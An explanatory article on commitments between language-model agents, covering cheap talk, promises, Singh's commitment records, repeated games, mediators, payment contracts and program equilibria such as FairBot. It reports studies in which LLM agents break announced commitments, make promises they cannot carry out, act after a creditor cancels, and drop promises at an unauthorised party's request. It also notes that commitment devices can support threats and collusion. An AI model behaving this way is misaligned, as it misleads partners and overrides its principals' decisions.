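# Commitments between language-model agents: announced intentions, promises and binding agreements

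## What announcements, promises and binding agreements are

A commitment between AI agents is one agent's undertaking to another about what it will do. Agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate, trade and share out work by sending each other messages. An agent often has to rely on what another says it will do before it can see what the other does. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, addresses part of the question of when this is safe. The philosophy of promising is also relevant, as is a line of computer science that treats commitments as records with a debtor and a creditor.

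### The shared bill

Five agents eat together and have agreed to split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment and costs 8 dollars. The cheap dish gives 5 dollars' worth and costs 2. Each agent tells the others that it will order the cheap dish, then orders in private. This game is called the Diner's Dilemma. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on six games, including this one.

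If everyone orders as announced, the bill is 10, each agent pays 2, and each is left with 3. If one agent orders the expensive dish instead, the bill rises to 16 and each share to 3.20, leaving that agent with 6.80 and the other four with 1.80 each. If all five order the expensive dish, the bill is 40, each pays 8, and each is left with 2, which is less than the 3 they would have had by ordering as announced.

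The expensive dish is nevertheless the better choice whatever the others do. Switching to it adds 6 to the bill, of which the agent pays only 1.20, and adds 5 to the agent's enjoyment, for a gain of 3.80. If *k* of the other four order the expensive dish, an agent gets 3 − 1.2*k* from the cheap dish and 6.8 − 1.2*k* from the expensive one, so the gain is the same for every *k*. The other four pay the remaining 4.80, so the group loses 1 in total each time somebody switches. The expensive dish is the better choice only because the bill is split, since an agent eating alone would get 3 from the cheap dish and 2 from the expensive one.

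The announcements are cheap talk, which means that sending them changes none of these numbers and does not limit what the sender may do afterwards. Cheap talk can carry information when the players' interests overlap enough, but a diner who wants the others to order the cheap dish has the same reason to say it will order that dish whether or not it intends to.

The best-known game of this type is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

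| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So both players defect and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who switched to cooperation alone would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. In the Diner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is five expensive dishes, and an agent that alone ordered the cheap dish would lose 1.80.

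According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. Games with this structure are social dilemmas. Dawes (1980) defined them in *Social Dilemmas* by two properties: each individual does better by defecting no matter what the others do, and all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

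### What turns an announcement into something more

An announcement is a statement to other agents of the action one intends to take, such as "I will order the cheap dish." If the speaker then orders the expensive dish, the announcement is broken. Shi and colleagues call every broken announcement a lie and a broken promise, and they counted one in 56.6% of their scenarios. Both terms are rather strong, since the experimenters assigned the announcements and told each model that it had made them. A change of mind also breaks an announcement, and in some games a player can depart from what it announced without hurting anyone.

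A promise adds an obligation. For the philosopher John Searle, undertaking that obligation is the point of promising, as getting somebody to act is the point of an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes that the obligation is unusual because it is voluntary and owed only to the person who received the promise, whereas everyone has a duty to everyone not to do harm. A diner who announces that they will order the cheap dish and then orders the other one surprises the table, but wrongs the others only if they had promised to order the cheap one.

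Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. Some hold that a promise binds because it leads the hearer to expect the speaker to keep it. If so, the hearer cannot cite the obligation as a reason for that expectation, since the obligation does not exist until the expectation does. An agent deciding whether to trust another agent's promise has the same problem. It learns nothing extra from the phrase "I promise" unless something else, such as a shared convention or a penalty, makes agents that use the phrase behave differently from agents that don't.

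In a joint commitment, each party owes it to the others to do its part. Margaret Gilbert, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, holds that such a commitment is more than a set of personal decisions. It forms once the parties have openly expressed their readiness to be committed together and all of them know that they have. Gilbert counts every promise as a joint commitment of speaker and hearer to a plan in which the speaker acts. For agents in a social dilemma, a narrower sense is more useful, in which every party has something to do. If one of five diners asks "we'll all order the cheap dish, agreed?" and the others say yes, they have made a joint commitment in this sense, and any of them can complain to another who orders something else.

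Unlike an announcement or a promise, a binding agreement changes the payoffs, because something other than the parties' goodwill carries out its terms or penalises a breach. If the restaurant fines any diner in the group 4 dollars for ordering the expensive dish, a diner who would have gained 3.80 dollars by ordering it loses 0.20 instead, so a selfish diner orders the cheap one. Thomas Hobbes thought that an agreement in which one side must perform first was worthless without some such power behind it, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition" and the side that went first would be at the other's mercy.

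Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built both situations into a board game for language models. Players pay chips to cross coloured squares and often need chips that only their partner holds. In the non-binding version, a player agrees to pay for some of its partner's later moves but may refuse when payment is due. In one of the contract versions, a structured file lists the squares each player will cover, software transfers the chip as soon as the partner tries to move there, and a player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero. The two deals can be worded in much the same way, but under the contract, keeping the deal no longer depends on the player's choice at the moment of payment.

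A commitment device is anything that prevents a player from going back on an announced action or leaves the player worse off for doing so. Some devices need no agreement between players. For example, a diner could leave a deposit with the waiter and lose it by ordering the expensive dish. Two devices that require the players' consent are payment contracts and mediators. A payment contract is an agreed transfer that depends on what the players do. A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule to choose actions for players who delegate their choice to it. Software also allows open-source games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is called a program equilibrium.

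### Commitments as records with a life cycle

A program can keep track of a promise only if the promise is defined exactly. The standard definition in research on multi-agent systems (software in which several independent programs interact) comes from Singh (1999), *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*. It gives a commitment four parts: a debtor, who is committed; a creditor, to whom the debtor is committed; a condition that the debtor is to bring about; and a context, the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Singh writes this as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), where debtor *x* is committed to creditor *y*, in group *G*, to bring about condition *p*.

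*Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later essay by Singh, puts more emphasis on conditions. The usual commitment is conditional, with an antecedent and a consequent. If an office assistant tells Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final, the assistant is the debtor, Alice is the creditor, the final agenda is the antecedent and the booked room is the consequent. When the agenda is final, the commitment is "detached", meaning that the assistant now has to act. When the room is booked, the commitment is discharged. A commitment that is detached and never discharged is violated. Six operations can change a commitment.

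| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | The debtor, by saying so or by taking on a role |
| Discharge | The condition comes about | The debtor, by acting |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The debtor is let off | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes debtor | The new debtor or the group |
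| Assign | Another agent becomes creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group |

Only the creditor can release a debtor from a commitment, and nobody can complain of it afterwards. A debtor can also back out by cancelling, but how freely it may do so depends on the policy in force. Singh allows anything from a commitment the debtor may drop at will to one it can never revoke, with conditional rules in between, such as one commitment lapsing only if another does. A commitment the debtor may drop at will and without penalty gives the creditor little more than an announcement would. The context may or may not have a means of enforcement. In Singh's example, a seller on eBay has undertaken to ship goods, and eBay can penalise a seller who fails to.

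Accounts differ on whether the creditor has to accept a commitment. Stephen Darwall, another of the philosophers in the encyclopedia's entry, compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can give to a person who refuses it. Cristiano Castelfranchi similarly required the creditor to share the goal and both sides to know it. Singh disagrees, arguing that a professor who posts a letter offering a student an assistantship is committed from the moment of posting, whatever the student knows or believes. A request, by contrast, needs the debtor's agreement. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment records to organise language agents that pass work to each other. In its protocol, a request puts no duty on the agent that receives it until that agent accepts, and the requesting agent must check evidence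 of completion before the record closes. The agents all serve one shared mission, so the protocol has not had to handle a party that gains by defaulting.

Language models do not reliably follow even the simple parts of this life cycle. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the role of an office assistant that had promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met. After the colleague directly cancelled the request, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still went ahead in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation but acts anyway when the condition comes up a few turns later. A partner could easily mistake this failure to keep track of a release for stubbornness.

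### What a valid promise requires

Searle also sets conditions on the promise itself. It must concern the speaker's own future act, so a speaker can promise to see to it that a colleague calls, but not the call itself. The hearer must want the act, or the utterance is closer to a threat ("order the expensive dish and I will too"). It must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must also intend to do it and be able to.

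Language agents most visibly fail the condition of being able to do what they promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a chatbot that says it will remind the user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. The paper calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the way it runs could carry it out. The agent may lack the tool (it offers to email a summary but has no email), it may not be running at the promised time, or the act may be one that somebody else has to perform, as in "a colleague will call you back". Whether a promise is empty in this sense depends on the agent's set-up when it makes the promise, so a partner who knows the set-up can detect an empty promise without waiting to see what the agent does.

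Intention is harder, because people disagree about whether language models have intentions. On Searle's account, an insincere promise is defective but still a promise, so the absence of an intention would not by itself release the speaker. Singh leaves mental states out of the definition of a commitment. For him, whether a commitment exists and whether the debtor has met it depend on what the parties said and did under the rules of their group. This is a considerable practical advantage for agents whose inner states nobody can inspect with much confidence. The definition doesn't settle whether such agents can have moral obligations, but two agents can hold each other to a delivery date without an answer to that question.

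### Language agents as parties

A language agent is a large language model set up to pursue a goal by sending messages and choosing actions. The model itself produces text in response to text. Software around it supplies a prompt that states the role, goal and rules. The software also passes on incoming messages and carries out the model's requests to use tools such as a calendar or a payment system. The model can go through several rounds of this before handing back control. Tang and colleagues observe that developers routinely tell the model which tools it has but almost never tell it whether it will run again afterwards.

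Older theory assumed that agents persist. Singh's *Commitments for Business Processes* lists a persistent identity first in its description of an agent. But anyone can start a language agent for one transaction and shut it down afterwards, so the threat of losing future business gives such an agent little reason to keep its commitments. Wyse and colleagues point out that it may also lack the stable reputation on which long-term reciprocity relies.

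A further complication is that the same model can run as many agents at once, and one agent has no access to what another promised unless a developer has given them a shared memory. The recipient of a promise may return the next day to the same model under the same name and find no record of it.

Whether an agent keeps a promise also depends on its prompt, which the operator can rewrite at any time and the partner usually cannot see. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of adding a paragraph that states who may cancel a promise. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B, a larger relative of the model above, dropped its promise without consulting the promisee in 64% of the runs where somebody with no say in the matter called it off. With the paragraph, the figure was 21%. Forgetting accounts for part of both figures, since the model also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 31% of runs without the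 paragraph and 25% with it. Even so, a model's good record under one prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

An agent acts for a person or a company, its principal. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who shares banking credentials with an agent and would not want it to accept a bad deal just because the other side asked nicely. An agent that puts its principal first always has a reason to abandon promises that turn out badly for the principal. It is also unclear whether the agent or the principal is the debtor. If the agent speaks for a company, the promise may be the company's, in which case it can outlive the agent and the creditor can pursue the company. If the promise is the agent's alone, the creditor may have nobody to pursue.

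When five language agents announce that they will order a cheap dish, three questions therefore arise for their partners. The first is whether such agents make commitments or only forecasts of their own behaviour that they treat as open to revision. The second is whether the others can verify a commitment, both beforehand, when the evidence lies in prompts, tools and code, and afterwards, when the orders may stay private. The third is whether the agents keep their commitments when they would gain by breaking them, as each diner here would by 3.80.

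## Theory: when words can be believed and what makes them binding

An announcement can carry information even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. This depends largely on how much the speaker would gain by misleading the hearer. In a social dilemma, the speaker would gain too much from misleading the hearer for words alone to work, so the players need something that changes the payoffs.

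### How much a costless message can convey

The theory of cheap talk began with messages about facts. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. Suppose one agent is to do a job for another, and only the agent doing the job knows how long it will take. Any length between 0 and 60 minutes is equally likely. The agent doing the job sends a message, and its partner then books a slot. The partner wants the slot to fit the job exactly, while the agent doing the job wants 3 minutes to spare. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the length of the slot booked and the length it wants.

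The partner cannot rely on an exact figure. If the partner took the figure at face value, an agent with a 20-minute job would say 23 minutes. If the partner subtracted 3 minutes from every figure, the agent would say 26.

A vaguer message works better. The agent says only whether the job is short (under 8 minutes), medium (8 to 28) or long (over 28), and the partner books the midpoint of that range, which is 4, 18 or 44 minutes. The agent with the 20-minute job would like 23 minutes, and 18 is the closest option, so it truthfully says "medium". The boundaries are the job lengths at which the agent is indifferent between two neighbouring messages. With an 8-minute job, it wants 11 minutes, which is 7 away from both 4 and 18.

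Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of such a game, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. For these payoffs, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that each interval is wider than the one before by four times the sender's bias. With a bias of 3 minutes, the intervals are 8, 20 and 32 minutes wide, and a fourth would not fit into the hour. With a bias of 15 minutes or more, even two do not fit, and the message carries no information. The three-way message cuts the average squared error to about 57, from 300 when the partner always books 30 minutes. Both sides gain equally from this reduction. Wolitzky adds that more outcomes become possible if either side can commit in advance, the sender to a rule for reporting or the receiver to a rule for responding.

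Whether a message can be believed also depends on its subject. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer learns nothing from praise for a single good, since the seller would praise it in any case. But the buyer can believe a statement about which good is better, because the seller does not care which one the buyer takes. This statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

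The audience also affects whether a message can be believed. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe cases in which a sender would lie to each of two receivers in private but can tell both the truth in public. For example, a company might want its lenders to think profits are high and its landlord to think they are low. A public statement that helps it with one hurts it with the other, which may be enough to keep the company honest.

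Even when interests coincide, a message may convey nothing. If the partner books 30 minutes whatever it hears, the agent has no reason to prefer one message over another, and if the agent picks its messages arbitrarily, the partner is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, consider it absurd in games where the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language agents also share a language, so the babbling equilibrium seems no more plausible for them, unless a developer has told one of them to disregard the messages it receives.

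### Announcements of intention

How long a job takes does not depend on what the hearer believes, but a speaker can change its intention, and may want to once it knows that the hearer believes the announcement. Farrell and Rabin therefore use two conditions. An announcement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if the hearer's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

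In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and have several equally good restaurants to choose from. Susan's announcement "I'm off to Eatery 2" meets both conditions. She would not want Roberto to believe it if she were going elsewhere, and if she thinks he believes it, she wants to go to Eatery 2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, "I will cooperate" meets neither. A speaker that means to cooperate gets 3 instead of 0 if the announcement persuades the other player to cooperate. A speaker that means to defect gets 5 instead of 1, so it has even more to gain from saying the same thing. Nor does the other player's belief give the speaker any reason to keep its word, since defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. A hearer who believed every word would still do better to defect. (People often cooperate anyway, which Farrell and Rabin put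 down to the value they place on cooperating with somebody who cooperates.)

The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt a stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch rabbits alone.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

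The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt rabbits. If Artemis announces "I will hunt stag", her announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. Robert Aumann, who devised these payoffs, objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough to make the announcement believable. Even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope also hunts rabbits. She wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she herself intends, so the announcement is not self-signalling. Charness (1998), who tested the objection on people, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

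If *p* is the probability that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope gets an average of 9*p* from hunting stag and 7 + *p* from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is at least 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin find the objection reasonable but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. One reason to agree is that Artemis gains by lying only if Calliope believes her, and if Artemis expects to be believed, she would do better to hunt the stag after all. The objection is strongest for a speaker that decided what to do before speaking and won't reconsider.

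An evolutionary argument also favours talk in this game. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) traces it to Robson (1990), who called it the secret handshake. Suppose everybody hunts rabbits and gets 7. A few newcomers send a new message, hunt stag with anyone who sends it back, and hunt rabbits with everyone else. They get 9 with each other and still get 7 with those who don't send the message. Impostors can send the message and then hunt rabbits, but they get only 8 from a newcomer. With Aumann's payoffs, newcomers get more than impostors as long as impostors make up less than an eighth of those who send the message. The handshake fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an impostor gets 5 from a newcomer and newcomers get only 3 from each other.

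### Repetition and reputation

In a social dilemma, an agreement made by talk alone leaves defection the better choice. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, point out that without repeated dealings, reputation or enforcement, keeping a contract may not be rational for either party, even though both would gain if both committed to keeping it. They also mention resolute choice, the view that it is rational to commit to keeping one's agreements because others will then be willing to make them. Such a commitment helps an agent only if its partners can distinguish it from an agent that merely claims to be resolute.

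The commitment has to be conditional, so that a player who defects loses the other's cooperation or incurs a penalty. If one player bound itself to cooperate unconditionally, the other would defect and get a payoff of 5.

Playing again is the simplest way to arrange this. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Under the *trigger strategy*, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. If both players follow it, each expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each round after it, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

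3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that each is a best reply to the other at every point in the game, including after a player has broken the agreement. Cooperation here depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Both would defect in a known last round, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

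The five diners of the Diner's Dilemma could use the same strategy, but they need a higher δ. Each diner gets 3 from keeping the agreement, 6.80 from breaking it alone and 2 once everybody breaks it, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79. The strategy works even if orders are private, because the others can tell from the bill that somebody ordered an expensive dish. They don't need to know who, since the punishment falls on the whole table.

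When partners change, reputation takes the place of repeated play, and it then does matter who defected. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule under which every player starts with a good label. Players cooperate when everyone in the current game has a good label and defect otherwise. A player gets a bad label by defecting against partners who all have good labels, but defecting against a partner with a bad label does not harm its own. To apply the rule, a player has to know the histories of its partner and of its partner's past partners, because otherwise it cannot tell cheats from players who punished them.

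Aumann's objection still applies, at least in part, to both devices. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes that each restrict output as long as the other does. The proposal is self-committing, but it is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cooperate at first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheat that persuades the other player to use the trigger strategy gets 5 instead of 1 in the first round, and is no worse off afterwards than if the two had never cooperated.

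### Mediators and payment contracts

A mediator can protect the players starting in the first round. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
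| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and when the other player delegates, it yields 3 instead of 1. The mediator needs neither money nor the power to fine anyone. The players only have to know its rule and trust it to follow that rule. In an open-source game, the players' programs can apply a similar rule without a third party.

Under a payment contract, players still choose their own actions. Suppose a player who defects while the other cooperates must pay the cooperator an amount *t*.

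| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 5 − *t*, that is, if *t* exceeds 2, and better against a defector if *t* exceeds 1. A payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, and since both then cooperate, neither has to pay. If the payment is between 1 and 2, a player does better to cooperate against a defector, but still does better to defect against a cooperator and pay.

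The diners could agree that anyone who orders the expensive dish pays a dollar to each of the other four. That costs 4 dollars, more than the gain of 3.80. Unlike with the restaurant's fine, the money stays among the diners. But they have to find out who ordered what, which the trigger strategy did not require.

Payments can also produce results that no choice of actions could give without them. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can do the other a favour worth 10 and gain nothing, or decline and gain 1. Without a payment, it declines. If the other player binds itself to pay 5 for the favour, the first player does it and both end up with 5.

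A one-sided offer is enough in that example. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that it isn't enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do not achieve cooperation if they can only commit unilaterally to making payments. The payoffs above show one way such offers can fail. Suppose each player has offered the other 2.50 for cooperating. Both then cooperate, the payments cancel, and each gets 3.

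One player now changes its offer, promising to pay the other 1.50 if only the other cooperates and 5 if both do. The other player then does better by cooperating, whatever the first player does. The first player has deliberately made its own cooperation too expensive, so it defects and ends up with 5 − 1.50 = 3.50, while the other gets only 1.50. Each player would gain by changing its offer in this way, so the pair of offers that led to cooperation is not stable. If a contract takes effect only once all parties accept it, the other player can refuse the new terms.

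### One theorem for all four devices

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single result that covers repetition, reputation, mediators and payment contracts. It applies to any game in which the players choose actions once and at the same time. If a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the game does, then under each of the four devices there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of that combination. Repetition and reputation require a high enough probability of another round, and reputation also requires the full record of partners' partners.

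As in the trigger strategy, the players in the proof do their part in the better combination and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it. With mediators and contracts, the players first propose terms and vote on them. Each player proposes and approves only the terms that lead to the better combination, and plays the original equilibrium if any other terms win. Under the contract in the proof, each player that does its part collects a fixed sum from every other player, and that sum is larger than anyone could gain by departing. When all players do their part, these payments cancel out.

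The theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible. As Tewolde and colleagues stress, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all four devices. In a repeated game, a player whose partner always defects gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Under the mediator, a player whose partner defects gets 1 by delegating or defecting and 0 by cooperating. A payment contract with *t* above 2 rules out mutual defection once it is in force, but if each player expects the other to reject it, neither gains by accepting. The theorem also does not predict which equilibrium a given group of agents will reach. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with language models, the four devices differed widely in how much cooperation they produced.

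So the players still have to coordinate, and talk can help them do it. The announcement "I will delegate to the mediator" is self-committing, because if the other player delegates, the speaker gets 3 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. A player that means to defect gains nothing by making the announcement, because it gets 1 whether the other player delegates or defects. Aumann's objection is therefore weak here, although it does apply to an invitation to start cooperating under the trigger strategy.

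### Commitment as a weapon

The economist Thomas Schelling argued around 1960 that a party able to bind itself can use that power to threaten as well as to promise. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 and would settle on 5 each. If one visibly binds itself to reject anything less than 8, the other does best to accept 2. If both do this, their demands add up to 16, so there is no deal and both get nothing. If each must decide without knowing whether the other has bound itself, there is an equilibrium in which each does so with probability 0.6. They then fail to agree 36% of the time and get 3.20 each on average, less than the 5 each would get if neither could bind itself.

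The devices that support cooperation can also support lopsided deals. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could defect every second round, insist that the other always cooperate, and threaten to defect forever otherwise. The exploited player would average 1.50 a round, still more than the 1 it would get if both always defected, while the other would average 4. This arrangement is also an equilibrium if the chance of further rounds is high enough.

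One way to limit threats is to require consent. The target of a threat would refuse to sign it, so a device that works only when everyone accepts it is much more useful for promises. Tewolde and colleagues consider only devices that leave players free to act as they could have without them. Requiring consent does not fully protect a weak bargainer, because the other side can still bind itself to refuse every contract except one that gives it 4 of the 6 points available from mutual cooperation. The weaker party would still do better than with no contract, getting 2 points instead of 1.

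Ruling out threats altogether would be impractical, since the trigger strategy is itself a threat. It is more useful to distinguish threats by how bad the threatened outcome is. In the theorem's proof, that outcome is always an equilibrium that the players could have ended up in without any agreement. However, Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to cooperate would become self-signalling if a cheater ended up sufficiently worse off than if it had never cooperated, so a harsher punishment can make a promise easier to believe.

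Another defence is for an agent to bind itself never to give in. A would-be blackmailer that knows this has nothing to gain from a threat. But if the agent reveals this commitment only after the blackmailer has bound itself, both lose.

None of these replies helps people outside the agreement. The two firms that restrict output are cooperating at their customers' expense, and both may consent gladly. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their devices could support this kind of collusion. Antitrust law treats even the talk that precedes collusion as suspect, and Farrell and Rabin think it should, although an invitation to collude is not self-signalling.

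## Theory: agreements between programs that read each other

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cannot act on the offer "I will cooperate if you do", because both players choose at once and neither sees the other's choice. In an open-source game, a player can write this offer into a program, since each player's program reads the other's text before choosing an action. Players cannot intervene after they submit their programs, so the program is the commitment, and it can depend on the other player's commitment. The examples below again use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

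### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz described a simple program of this kind. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate without a second round, a fine or a mediator.

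The agreement holds because nobody can change what the program does without changing its text. But if one player's copy has an extra space or a renamed variable, both programs defect and each player gets 1, even though the two programs follow the same rule. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable texts, but that helps only with variants somebody thought of beforehand. Two language agents from different companies would almost never submit the same text unless their developers had agreed on it.

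A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither reaches an answer. Programs can avoid this by reasoning about each other without running each other, or by making sure that the chain of runs ends.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

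FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

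The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S* itself. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there is a proof of *S*, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *S* is true. This follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it.
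2. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *S*.
3. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues outline why the second step works. Their argument uses the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs cooperate." Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way. If somebody had a proof of the sentence, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if there is a proof of the sentence, both programs cooperate. But that is the sentence itself, so this argument proves it, and the programs do cooperate.

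The same argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof that the other program cooperates. To infer "both defect" from "there is a proof that both defect", the proof system would have to rule out that there is also a proof that both cooperate. That requires proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed that a consistent system of this type cannot do.

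The outcome therefore depends heavily on which action requires a proof. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, which reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs find a proof of mutual defection and defect, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. Critch and colleagues conclude that organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal could turn on each other if they became more transparent.

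Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used a symmetry argument to solve the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect while CUPOD cooperates, giving them payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively.

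A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but Critch and colleagues show that two FairBots that look only at proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If the programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. However, a ready-made proof works only for programs built to a similar standard.

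FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it, including versions of itself written in other programming languages. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. This gives developers a reason to write code that others can check. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns FairBot 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator and earns 5.

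### Running the other program

The other repair lets programs run their opponents but adds a way to stop. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own text as input and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each may run the other in turn, but eventually one run cooperates immediately. Every run above it copies that action, so both players cooperate. On average, a program starts a chain of (1 − *e*)/*e* runs, which is 9 if *e* is 0.1 and 99 if it is 0.01. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

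A larger *e* reduces computation but makes a player easier to exploit. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*e*. This is no more than the 3 from cooperating as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

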